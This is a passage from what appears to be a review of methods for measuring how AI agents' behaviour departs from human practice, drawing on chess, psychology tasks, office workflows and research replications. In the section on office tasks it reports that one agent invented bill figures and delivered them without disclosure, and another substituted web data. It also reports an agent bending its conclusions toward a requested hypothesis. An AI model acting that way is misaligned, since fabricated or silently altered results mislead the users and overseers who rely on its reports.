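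| Natasha Regan, Women's International Master | Its analysis differed from that of top engines and even from top grandmasters' play | Engines and grandmasters |
| Yoshiharu Habu, shogi champion | It moves its king to the centre of the board, which looks perilous to a person | Shogi theory |

The DeepMind researchers say that AlphaZero seems to value material (the total worth of a side's pieces) less than people do, and gives it up early for gains that come much later.

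Kasparov and Sadler saw something human in AlphaZero, while Habu and Natasha Regan stressed how it differed from human play. These remarks are compatible because the commentators had different comparisons in mind. A program can look human next to older engines and still break a rule that every shogi professional follows. An evaluator who asks experts whether a style looks human should also ask what they are comparing it with.

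These remarks are weak evidence of what grandmasters generally thought, since DeepMind chose them for its own announcement. The commentators also knew the games were a machine's, which may have led them to notice differences or, like Kasparov, to enjoy a resemblance. The remarks are useful because in them the commentators name particular habits, such as giving up material early, that others can check.

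### Turning remarks into features

Sadler and Natasha Regan later tested some of their own impressions of AlphaZero's play. According to New in Chess, which published their book *Game Changer* in 2019, they had access to far more games than DeepMind had released, and they formed hypotheses about why AlphaZero played as it did. DeepMind's team helped to confirm or refute these hypotheses, partly by running experiments.

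A remark becomes testable when someone turns it into a feature a program can count. For example, the remark about material could become the share of games in which a player is at least a pawn behind at move 20 without having blundered. An evaluator could then compare AlphaZero's share with that of grandmasters. Zahavy and colleagues used similar features, including castling side, pawn structure and preferred opening moves, to show that their AlphaZero-style players differed from one another.

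*Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a paper on teams that combine human and machine players, starts from experts' descriptions of human play. Earlier writers had documented "invisible moves", good moves that people miss because of a bias. To check how human Maia is, the researchers looked for signs of these biases in its play.

1. They turned the biases into features of a move: whether it goes backwards, stays near the side of the board, gives check, captures a piece or castles.
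2. They generated games in which a team of Maia and Leela played Stockfish, choosing at random between the two programs' recommendations.
3. They kept the positions in which Maia and Leela recommended different moves.
4. They compared how often each feature appeared in the two programs' recommendations.

Most of the biases appeared in Maia's moves. It castled more often than Leela and tended to bring out its pieces, as chess clubs teach beginners to do. It did not show the expected bias against backward moves.

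Maia may not have learned this bias, or the feature may be too coarse to detect it. The bias concerns good backward moves that people overlook, but the count includes every routine retreat, which could easily hide a difference in the overlooked moves. The comparison can't distinguish the two explanations because it contains no human moves. An evaluator could distinguish them by counting how often people, Maia and Leela each miss a backward move when it is the best one.

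Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik worked with researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain on a way to look for human ideas inside AlphaZero. ChessBase's *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that they used historical games and components of Stockfish 8, an engine whose evaluation rules strong players had helped to write. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* says that AlphaZero's internal representations resemble human concepts. This does not make its play human-like, because a program can represent king safety and still give it less weight than a person would.

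Methods that start from a list of concepts or features can find only strategies that someone has already described. Predicting people's reactions to moves could avoid the need for a list. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) aims to do this, and treats "brilliant", "aesthetically appealing" and "creative" as closely related in chess. Such a predictor would be of limited use for measuring departure from human practice, since it would favour strange moves that people admire over those they find ugly or pointless.

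### Who should judge, and how much they can read

Human judges are most useful for noticing strategies that no formal measure captures. For example, nobody had defined "pressing the handle with the back of the hand" as a category before the judges objected to it. To notice such strategies in skilled work, judges have to know how people normally do it. Rautureau and Piette point out that most of the available judges for less popular games are novices, which makes their verdicts less reliable.

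Rautureau and Piette plan to have judges rate specific qualities, such as aggressiveness, tactical depth and the use of traps, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They plan to compare these ratings with those for human players. This would make it easier to see whether judges who disagree are reacting to different things.

Expert judges are also influenced by how people play in their own time, so an unchanged agent may look more "human" to each new group of judges, just as its departure score can fall when the reference games are newer.

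The largest practical limit is judges' time. In the chess experiment, each judge needed about two hours for eight short games, including instructions and breaks, so 192 games took 48 hours. At that rate, 10,000 games would take 2,500 hours, and the record of an agent's work on a long programming task may take much longer to read than a five-minute game.

Showing judges randomly sampled trajectories does not help much if the strange behaviour is rare. If an agent uses an unusual strategy in 1 of every 1,000 trajectories, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. It makes more sense to give judges the trajectories flagged by a less labour-intensive measure, such as excess surprise. The judges can then dismiss harmless oddities, but they will never see a strange strategy that the measure scored as ordinary.

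## Comparing language models' choices with records of human choices

To use the chess method on a language model, an evaluator needs records of many people facing the same kind of decision, and a fixed list of options at each step. Psychology experiments supply both, because researchers record every choice that hundreds of volunteers make in the same simple task. The evaluator can then train a predictor on those choices and score the language model's choices against it.

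### Twenty-five psychology tasks

*Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turns 25 psychology experiments into text games that a language model can play. In one, the player draws cards from four decks, some of which pay better in the long run. In N-back, the player sees a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In other games, the player accepts or rejects a proposed split of money, or pumps up a balloon that earns points until it bursts.

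For each task, Cao and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. Its inputs are the current options and the player's earlier choices and results. The researchers used about 80% of the human records for training and the rest to select and test the networks.

In 23 of the tasks, players choose from a list. On average, the networks predicted the choices of people whose data was held back for testing 37.6 percentage points more accurately than random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 57.5% in a task with up to 27 options to 98.2% in the balloon task. In one task, a simpler statistical model predicted people's choices better than the network (79.1% against 76.1%), so the human reference could still improve.

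### The similarity score rewards repetition

The basic score, S, is the average surprise of the player's choices with the sign reversed. Cao and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. They rescale the score for each task:

completeness = (S of the agent − S of random choice) / (S of people − S of random choice).

An agent that scores like a random chooser gets 0, and one that scores like the held-out people gets 1. An agent can score above 1 if its choices are more predictable than people's.

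When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna played N-back without any record of earlier letters, it could not tell whether the current one matched. It answered "non-match" 96.3% of the time, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matches and on non-matches) was 49.7%, about chance. Its completeness was 1.10. With the full history, its balanced accuracy rose to 77.5%, but its completeness fell to 0.98.

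A program that always answers "non-match" does better still, with an average surprise of 0.249 nats compared with 0.458 for people. It resembles the agent that always plays A in the earlier three-move example.

Cao and colleagues therefore also report the KL divergence per decision, which is 0.249 nats for the program that always answers "non-match". Two other language models had divergences between 0.042 and 0.197 nats in N-back when they could use a record of earlier letters, so this measure correctly places them closer to people than the program is.

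In most of these tasks, each answer is a single number, which the model outputs as one token. To estimate the models' answer probabilities, Cao and colleagues resubmitted every saved prompt to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, two models with public parameters, and requested the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. They could do this for 20 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's interface does not return these probabilities.

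The table gives averages over the 20 tasks.

| Player | Average surprise (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| People held back for testing | 0.438 | about 0 |
| Always makes the network's most probable choice | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Always makes the same choice (the best-scoring one) | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Chooses at random | 1.151 | 0.302 |
| DeepSeek, no memory | 0.637 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek, full history | 0.409 | 0.146 |
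| Qwen, no memory | 0.713 | 0.166 |
| Qwen, full history | 0.555 | 0.136 |

DeepSeek with its full history is about as human-like as people when measured by surprise. Its divergence from people is nearly half that of a random chooser, and slightly greater than that of a player that always makes the most common human choice.

The figure of about zero for people is not a true human-to-human baseline. Nobody can observe one person's probabilities, so Cao and colleagues used people's excess surprise, which is zero whenever the network is right about people on average, however much they differ. Suppose half of all people always open the left door first and the other half always open the right. The network gives each door 50% and the human figure is zero, yet each person's divergence from the network on that choice is 1 bit (0.69 nats). The network can reduce this problem by learning a player's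 habits during the game. But a typical person's divergence may still be well above zero, and nobody knows how much of the language models' 0.14 is ordinary individual variation.

### Results by model and memory

Cao and colleagues tested each model with five kinds of memory. At each decision, the model received either nothing from earlier rounds, the last six records, the six most relevant records, summaries of earlier events along with the latest records, or everything. They ran each combination of model and memory five times per task. The table gives average completeness over the 23 tasks.

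| Model | No memory | Last six | Six most relevant | Summaries | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Every kind of memory raised every model's score, but mostly by making choices more predictable. For DeepSeek and Qwen, lower entropy accounted for 76% to 95% of the gain with three of the four kinds of memory. With the fourth, which consisted of the six most relevant records, the divergence from people increased. None of the changes in divergence was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Cao and colleagues conclude that memory made the models more predictable rather than more human-like, which they could not have determined from completeness alone.

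### Human-like choices and optimal choices

In 17 of the tasks, each decision has a best answer, so an evaluator can measure an agent's performance separately from how human-like its choices are. Across the kinds of memory, the two usually rose together, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. People are fairly good at many of these tasks, so an agent that improves will often make more human-like choices.

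N-back and a task set in a castle are exceptions. In the castle task, the player opens one of three doors and then another of three to collect resources whose prices change. DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Luna together scored 0.251 nats better on similarity when given the full history than when given only the last six records, but they reached the best final room slightly less often.

The castle task also shows that a score averaged over decisions can miss a strange pattern across the whole game. With its full history, GPT-5.6 Luna had a completeness of 1.25, yet it repeated its previous first door 95.8% of the time. Cao and colleagues' human-trained network did so 49.5% of the time when it played by itself. In the balloon task, people tried to pump each balloon about 37 times, while every combination of model and memory averaged between 1.5 and 5.3 pumps. Such counts are easier to interpret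 than a divergence, but an evaluator has to think of the right thing to count.

Many earlier studies replay a person's game and ask the model for the next choice at each step, so the model never has to deal with the results of its own choices. Cao and colleagues compared replay with free play in four tasks. During replay, the models' choices differed from the imposed ones about half the time. The kind of memory with the best similarity score differed between replay and free play in four of eight combinations of task and model.

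Free play is the better test of an agent, but it can lead to situations that few or no people reached, where the network has to extrapolate. As with other imitators, a low divergence there is weak evidence that the agent chooses as people would. Cao and colleagues suggest asking people to make decisions from the histories that agents generate. This should be practical in tasks this simple, and it would test the network where it is least reliable.

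### Programs that describe the difference

An evaluator cannot tell from a divergence of 0.146 nats what DeepSeek does differently from people. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for readable programs that predict each player's choices, then compared the programs. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs to raise their score.

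The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple computer opponents, or bots. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, choosing each move based on the last few moves. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves. Wang and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against each bot, with the same payoffs and similar instructions, for 90,000 choices per model.

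Each candidate program receives both players' last moves and the reward, updates its memory, and outputs probabilities for the player's next move. AlphaEvolve scored programs on how well they predicted held-out games and how simple they were. The best programs predicted every player much better than a standard model from behavioural economics. They predicted people and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B about as well as a recurrent network did, and predicted the other three models better.

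For each player, Wang and colleagues then picked the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best. All of these programs estimate the value of each move from past rewards and keep a record of the opponent's habits. They differ in the size of that record.

| Program fitted to | Record of the opponent | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often it has played each move | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often it has played each move | 3 |
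| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move has followed each of its previous moves | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | A three-dimensional table of moves | 27 |

To see why the size matters, suppose a bot plays paper after rock, scissors after paper and rock after scissors 90% of the time. It uses all three moves about equally often, so a record with three entries can't predict its next move, but a record with nine entries predicts it 90% of the time. The human program could still learn to beat this bot from the rewards, but probably more slowly. The actual games are consistent with this. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 found winning strategies sooner than people did, although people eventually reached a similar win rate.

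The program fitted to people predicted the language models' choices less well than the models' own programs did, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues refitted each program's numerical parameters to the new player's data before this test, so the gap reflects the structure of the programs and not just their parameter values.

Describing the difference this way lets an evaluator make new predictions. If the programs are right, the Gemini models should have their largest advantage over people against bots that play each move equally often but in a regular order, and anyone can build such a bot to check. The description also helps a supervisor decide whether the departure matters, because the same divergence could come from an agent stuck in a bad habit or from one that exploits its opponents better than people can. The Gemini models are exploiting their opponents better, and Wang and colleagues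 warn that the same ability could let models outmanoeuvre people in negotiations.

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses and do not claim that people or models think this way. Many programs predicted the data almost equally well, so the finding depends partly on the preference for simple ones. The researchers confirmed that most of the well-fitting programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro keep some record of the opponent. That supports the general design, but the main finding is about the record's size. The human program describes an average player, and an expert might keep a larger record. All the researchers worked at Google, which develops the Gemini models.

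The language model that writes the programs in this search draws on published theories of human behaviour, so it may also be worse at describing a strategy unlike anything in those theories.

### Fixed habits and misleading averages

An earlier comparison, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion about who adapts better. It tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in rock-paper-scissors against bots that each followed a rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss.

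| The bot's rule | People's wins minus the bot's | Models' wins minus the bot's |
|---|---|---|
| After a win, repeat the move. After a loss, play the move that beats it. | +2.01 | +4.50 |
| After a loss, repeat the move. After a win, play the move that loses to it. | +6.42 | −6.44 |

One habit explains both of the models' results. After losing, many of them usually switched to the move that loses to the one they had just played. For example, a model that lost with rock against paper would switch to scissors. Scissors beats the first bot, which repeats paper after winning with it, but loses to the second, which switches from paper to rock. The models kept the habit against both bots, whereas people adjusted. Against the second bot, people repeated their winning moves more often, which is the right reply because that bot repeats its losing moves.

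Wang and colleagues used newer models than the other study and games of 300 rounds instead of 50, and each of the six older models played each of these bots only three times. Both studies found clear departures from human play, but in opposite directions, so a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, the players know the probability that the game will continue after each round.

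| Chance of another round | People who cooperated | Models, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2% | 33.3% | 0% and 100% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 38.4% | 1.6% and 100% |
| 75% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 0.8% and 98.7% |

In the last row, the averages for people and models are almost identical, even though DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always did. Averaging the models hides these opposite behaviors, which are two of the largest departures from human choices in the study.

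Classic games pose a further problem because language models' training data includes discussions of them. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists 15 earlier comparisons. In most of them, the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution than people. He argues that models retrieve the textbook answer, while people work under mental limits. Teo offers no new data, but one test he proposes, rewording the game to see whether the model's choices change, would be easy to run. If they do change, the departure score depends partly on whether the model recognised the game.

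### From short tasks towards open-ended behaviour

The human data in these experiments are unusually good. Cao and colleagues had records from more than 500 people for most tasks, and from about 47,000 for one gambling task. What counts as a single choice is also clear, because most tasks offer two to five options at each step.

However, their way of computing divergence would fail for most agents that do longer work. DeepSeek and Qwen answered without reasoning first, but when a model reasons before it acts, the probability of an action depends on that reasoning, and an evaluator would have to average over all the reasoning the model could have generated. In practice that means running the agent many times from the same point, which takes little compute in rock-paper-scissors but a lot in a programming task.

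Some researchers use website records to study less restricted behaviour. *A Computational Framework for Evaluating Human-likeness in LLMs' Open-ended Human Behaviors* (Lei, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compares the distributions of language models' and real users' behaviour in online shopping, answering questions on open topics, and moving around cities. It measures rationality, consistency and diversity. Even the best language model differed significantly from real users. The diversity measure should detect a model that always does the most typical thing.

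Shopping is a useful case because shoppers take many actions towards a goal. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare models with records of real customers, action by action. They object that most evaluations of simulated people measure only whether human raters find them believable.

Human judges are still needed alongside such comparisons. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) combines measures of distributional similarity with human judgments of simulated shopping sessions. Judges preferred the real user's session in 74% of comparisons with a new simulator, RecVerse, and in 98% of comparisons with an earlier one, STA. RecVerse imitates shoppers better, but the judges could still usually tell which shopper was real.

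## Comparing how agents and people carry out computer work

In a psychology experiment, the evaluator knows which options the participant had at each step, but a person preparing a slide deck or fixing a bug can open any program and type anything into it. To compare people and agents on such work, researchers record both doing the same task, then describe the recordings in the same terms.

### Why clicks and commands do not line up

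In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents on 16 office and programming tasks. The human recordings logged each mouse and keyboard action with a screenshot and averaged 5,831 actions. The researchers then merged consecutive key presses and scrolls into single actions and two quick clicks into a double click, which reduced the average to 981. Agents averaged 34 steps. Much of this gap probably comes from what counts as an action, because an agent can enter a whole file in one step, while a person types a phrase, clicks and types again.

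Different actions can also achieve the same thing. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a screen-reader user who presses Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user points at with the mouse. The same happens with coding agents. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes two agents that solved the same programming task through very different trajectories, and notes that raw trajectories are not directly comparable.

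### Workflow induction

Wang and colleagues use the same procedure for people and agents, called workflow induction, which turns a recording into a sequence of labelled steps. Each step is one or more actions that achieve a distinguishable sub-goal.

1. Compare consecutive screenshots pixel by pixel and cut the recording wherever the picture changes a lot, as it does when someone switches from a browser to a code editor.
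2. Merge neighbouring segments that belong together. The first stage cuts too often, since zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels. A language model that can read images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decides which segments to merge.
3. Have the model write a sub-goal for each segment. For example, adjusting column widths, making the header row bold and adding borders become "apply formatting to data sheet".
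4. Group the steps into larger ones, and label those by summarising the labels below them, until one label covers the whole task.

The same model then checked the results. On average, it judged that the actions fitted the label in 92.8% of a person's steps and 95.6% of an agent's, and that 83.8% of a person's steps and 98.1% of an agent's were distinct from their neighbours. The researchers' own judgments agreed substantially with the model's. The first check is lenient because the researchers told the model to accept any actions that attempt to make progress towards the goal, and to accept a step with no actions. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of how much people rely on AI, reused the procedure with GPT-5.1 and produced some empty steps, with labels such as "No meaningful action visible".

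It is also unclear how the second stage works. Wang and colleagues describe it as merging by meaning, but in their printed prompt they ask the model only whether two screens show the same software. If they used that prompt as printed, a person who moves between a spreadsheet, a browser and a slide editor would get many steps, while an agent that does everything in a terminal would get few.

### Matching steps and order preservation

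To compare two workflows, the model pairs up the steps that do the same thing, and the researchers correct the pairs by hand. One step can pair with several. The pairs give two measures:

- Matching steps is the share of all the steps in both workflows that have a partner.
- Order preservation is the share of matched steps that come in the same order in both workflows. If lines connect the partners, a step is out of order when its line crosses another.

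Suppose the task is to make slides about a company's sales.

| Person's steps | Agent's steps |
|---|---|
| 1. Open the sales files | 1. Install software packages |
| 2. Clean the data in a spreadsheet | 2. Open the sales files |
| 3. Draw charts | 3. Write a program that cleans the data and draws charts |
| 4. Build the slides | 4. Generate the slides |
| 5. Check the slides against the instructions | |

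The person's step 1 pairs with the agent's step 2, steps 2 and 3 with the agent's step 3, and step 4 with the agent's step 4. Four of the person's five steps and three of the agent's four have a match, so the matching-steps score is 7 out of 9, or 78%. The paired steps come in the same order for both, so order preservation is 100%. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

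| Change to the example | Matching steps | Order preservation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% |
| The agent generates the slides before it analyses the data | 78% | 29% |
| The labelling model splits the person's last step into three | 64% | 100% |
| The agent cannot read the files and invents the figures, but its steps get the same labels | 78% | 100% |

The score falls in the third row even though nobody behaved differently. The agent does something no honest worker would do in the last row, but its score stays the same.

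### What people and agents did on the 16 tasks

For each task, Wang and colleagues hired three professionals through the freelancing site Upwork and let them use any software they liked, which gave 48 human trajectories. Four agents did the same tasks, producing another 64 trajectories: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. Most tasks came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The tasks included analysing stock prices, extracting figures from images of bills, writing a job description and designing a company's web page.

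| Pair compared | Matching steps |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |
| A person and an agent | 74.6% |
| A person working without AI tools and an agent that got to the end of the task | 84.4% |

The first row is a human-to-human baseline, which many of the earlier methods lack. Agents that reached the end matched people about as closely as people matched each other. Some of this agreement comes from counting only those agents, since an agent that gets stuck looking for files has few steps to match. Order preservation was 99.8%, but it could hardly be much lower in tasks like these, because people and agents both have to open data before charting it.

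In the results by domain, the quality of the work has little relation to how closely agents' methods match people's. Programs measure the success rates by checking each task at several points.

| Domain | Tasks | Matching steps | People's success | Agents' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 4 | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Engineering | 4 | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation and administration | 4 | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
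| Writing | 2 | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 2 | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that people and agents share 83.0% of their steps, which is the unweighted average of the figures for five domains. Weighting those figures by number of tasks gives 84.7%, and no reasonable weighting gives the 74.6% for all pairs. The domain figures therefore probably cover only the agents that finished and the people who worked without AI tools. The success rates cover all four agents, which were 2025 systems, and newer ones would presumably do better.

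Design was the only category where the match was not significantly above 50%, which the researchers treat as chance. They don't explain why they chose 50%, and the match between workflows for two different tasks would be a better baseline.

Agents and people differed most in how they carried out the steps they shared. Agents wrote programs in 93.8% of cases, and the exceptions in data analysis and administration were runs that stalled while looking for files. People cleaned data in Excel or a programming notebook and made slides in PowerPoint. For the web page, people browsed templates and moved elements on a canvas. One OpenHands agent drew the page with a Python image library, the other wrote HTML, and ChatGPT Agent used an image generator. On one design task, ChatGPT Agent tried the design program Figma, spent many steps working out how to use it, and then went back to writing code.

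Wang and colleagues compared the smaller steps inside each step they had matched between an agent and a person. Agents matched 34.9% of these smaller steps when the person was also writing programs, and 7.1% when the person was not. They report no such figure for two people, so ordinary variation between people may account for part of the low agreement. Still, the gap between the two figures is strong evidence that the agents work more like programmers than like typical office workers.

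Both measures largely miss the most worrying departure, in which agents replace data they have trouble reading. One agent, unable to read images of bills, entered plausible made-up numbers into a spreadsheet and delivered it without mentioning this in its visible reasoning. Another had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports it had been given, so it searched the web for other copies. Wang and colleagues found that the induced labels often repeated the user's instruction in such cases. A label might read "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed" when the agent had invented all five entries, and that step would match the step of a person who had actually read the receipts. When the researchers gave the first agent a person's workflow for the bills, it read them one by one and completed the task correctly.

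### Searching for music

In *Same Outcomes, Different Journeys*, Movin, Hauff and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with people on a narrower kind of work, with more people per task. Each of the ten tasks took place in the Spotify app and required several searches. One task was to find the composer of the soundtrack for a Netflix series about chess and play the first track of the composer's newest album. Thirty-nine participants made 150 attempts on their own phones. The agent, AppAgent running on GPT-5, tried each task five times.

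GPT-5 could answer seven of the ten questions without opening the app. The researchers therefore told the agent to find everything in the app, and discarded 11 of the 50 runs because the agent still used what it already knew or took a similar shortcut. They had also avoided giving human participants tasks whose answers those participants already knew.

| Measure | Agent | Participants |
|---|---|---|
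| Successful attempts | 56.4% | 53.3% |
| Median number of actions | 11 | 18 |
| Similarity of the first search query to a participant's | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Most common next screen after a playlist | Artist (83%) | Player (50%) |
| Most common next screen after a podcast's page | Search (76%) | Episode (67%) |

The agent succeeded about as often as people did, and its first queries were as similar to people's first queries as those were to each other. But it moved through the app differently, and kept returning to the search page while people browsed and branched out from the same screens.

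Movin and colleagues also compared agents' and people's most frequent moves from one screen to another. They measured overlap as the number of moves on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share seven moves have an overlap of 7 out of 13, or 0.54, which was the result for all tasks pooled. Averaged over separate tasks, the overlap was 0.44 for the top ten moves and 0.29 for the top twenty.

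These overlaps are harder to interpret than the query scores because the researchers give no overlap between two groups of people. The agent also had at most five valid runs per task, against about 15 human attempts, so its rarer moves would differ from people's partly by chance. The percentages in the table are better evidence that the agent used a different method, although its instructions may have contributed to this. The researchers had told the agent that if information was not on the screen, its only option was to search for it and navigate to it. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher (2026) found a similar habit in web agents without that instruction, which took the shortest path when given no user preferences. That study had no human participants for comparison.

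### Four levels of description

Mohanbabu and colleagues argue that workflow induction may describe the same goal in different words because the model labels each recording separately. They also argue that comparing broad steps hides differences in how people carry them out. Their system, MAP, describes each recording at four linked levels.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Operation | Click |
| Function and consequence | Select a button, which closes a dialog box |
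| Method | Add page numbers in a text document |
| Goal | Export a spreadsheet as a PDF |

Fixed rules assign the operations and functions. Claude Sonnet 5 chooses most of the other labels from fixed lists, including one of 14 methods, and writes the goals as free text.

One study applied MAP to recordings of 30 tasks performed by eight sighted people, eight blind people and two agents, one of which used a screen reader. One of its scores, pattern similarity, ranges from 0 to 100 and compares how often runs of one to three labels occur in two recordings.

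| Level | Two sighted people | A sighted person and the agent without a screen reader |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86.2 | 42.8 |
| Methods | 76.8 | 73.5 |
| Goals | 76.8 | 77.5 |

In methods and goals, the agent was about as close to sighted people as they were to one another, but its operations were far from theirs. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result, and this comparison has a human baseline at each level. Whether an agent appears to depart from human practice therefore depends largely on the level of description.

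To test whether MAP could protect people's privacy, the researchers trained a classifier to tell which of the 18 people and agents had produced a recording. It recognised the agents' recordings 83.3% of the time from the function labels, but only 20.0% of the time from the higher-level method labels. A supervisor who reads only a list of methods would miss most of what sets the agents apart.

Mohanbabu and colleagues also report that agents leave out things people do, such as seeking help and closing extra windows. As part of their evidence, they count 45 distinct goals for the agent and 86 for sighted people, but this comparison is unfair because the agent's count comes from 30 recordings and the human count from 240. Their rates are more convincing. Blind people muted the screen reader's speech 3.26 times per 100 actions, while the agent with a screen reader did so 0.02 times, although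 an agent that does not listen to the speech has no reason to mute it.

MAP's fixed lists solve the problem of wording but can hide new methods. The researchers instruct the model to choose the closest label and to answer "unknown" only when none applies. It found a label for 99.2% of the fields in their main dataset. This is a sign of good coverage, as the researchers say, but it also means that a strange new method would probably get a familiar name. The labels also contain ordinary errors. The model's choice of method agreed with a human annotator's for 79.5% of actions, and most of the errors the researchers inspected concerned where one step ends and the next begins.

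### Seventy-three teams with the same data

An earlier project provides a much larger human reference. In it, 73 teams of social scientists each used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the task to two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They ran each agent 20 times and compared the runs with the work of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

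| Measure | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models per team or run | 15.9 | 17.9 | 52.9 |
| Models that found no clear effect | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Teams or runs that used a change/flow measure of immigration | 10% | 40% | 60% |

The agents' estimates were mostly close to people's, though the agents made some different choices in reaching them. The clearest exception was a combined score for several survey questions, where both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction.

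None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched a human one. This is weak evidence of a departure from human practice, because each model combines many decisions (the researchers coded 174 of them). Two people's choices would presumably seldom match exactly either, as with long sequences of Go moves.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. In 90% of its runs, Claude Code now concluded that the data supported it, up from 10% before, while its estimates hardly changed. An evaluator who compared only the estimates with people's would have missed the change in its conclusions.

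An evaluator can't easily get 73 teams for every task. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) instead scores Claude Code against the decisions behind 152 published papers, in generating ideas, designing experiments and writing up. This covers far more topics but gives only one human example of each, so a good researcher who would have chosen a different experiment would also get a low score.

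In software engineering, the large recent studies compare agents with one another. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), for example, found that agents with nearly the same success rates had reproducibly different workflows.

### How many people, and what they used

When a study samples only a few people per task, an agent that uses a common method can appear to depart from human practice because nobody in the sample happened to use it. If one in five professionals uses a method, the chance that none of three sampled professionals uses it is 0.8³, or 51%.

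| People per task | Study with about this many | Chance of missing a method that 1 person in 5 uses | Chance of missing one that 1 in 20 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wang and colleagues | 51% | 86% |
| 8 | Mohanbabu and colleagues (sighted people) | 17% | 66% |
| 15 | Movin and colleagues | 4% | 46% |
| 73 | The immigration project | practically 0% | 2% |

A sample of three people is enough to show that agents write programs where most people use ordinary software, because that difference recurs across tasks, but it is too small to show that an agent's approach to any one task is unusual.

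People used AI tools in about a quarter of the human workflows that Wang and colleagues studied. In three-quarters of those, they used AI for single steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, and in the rest they handed it the whole task.

| Compared with people working without AI | Matching steps | Speed of work |
|---|---|---|
| Others working without AI | 84.0% | – |
| People using AI for single steps | 76.8% | 24.3% faster |
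| People handing the whole task to AI | 40.3% | 17.7% slower |

People who handed over the task spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's work. The last row rests on only three workflows, a quarter of a quarter of 48. Still, these people were further from their colleagues than the average agent was (74.6%). If more people come to work this way, the human reference will shift, as it did in Go after 2016. The new reference will consist largely of checking what agents have done.

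An evaluator can exclude everyone who used AI to get a reference for unaided work. In Wang and colleagues' data, that would leave about 36 workflows, or little more than two people per task.

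## Separating strategy from scaffold, skill and chance

An agent and a person may do the same work differently for reasons other than strategy. The agent may be more or less skilled, its software may favour certain ways of working, or it may have done something unusual on a particular attempt. A departure score needs a control for each of these. The best-developed controls come from studies that compare agents with each other, because researchers can run an agent on the same task as often as they like.

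### Chance

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three language models on 500 programming tasks under two scaffolds, the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions. With ten runs per setting, they collected 60,000 trajectories. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these early differences grew into different ways of solving the task. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable token, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers process requests together still affect the output. A single trajectory is therefore weak evidence of an agent's usual strategy.

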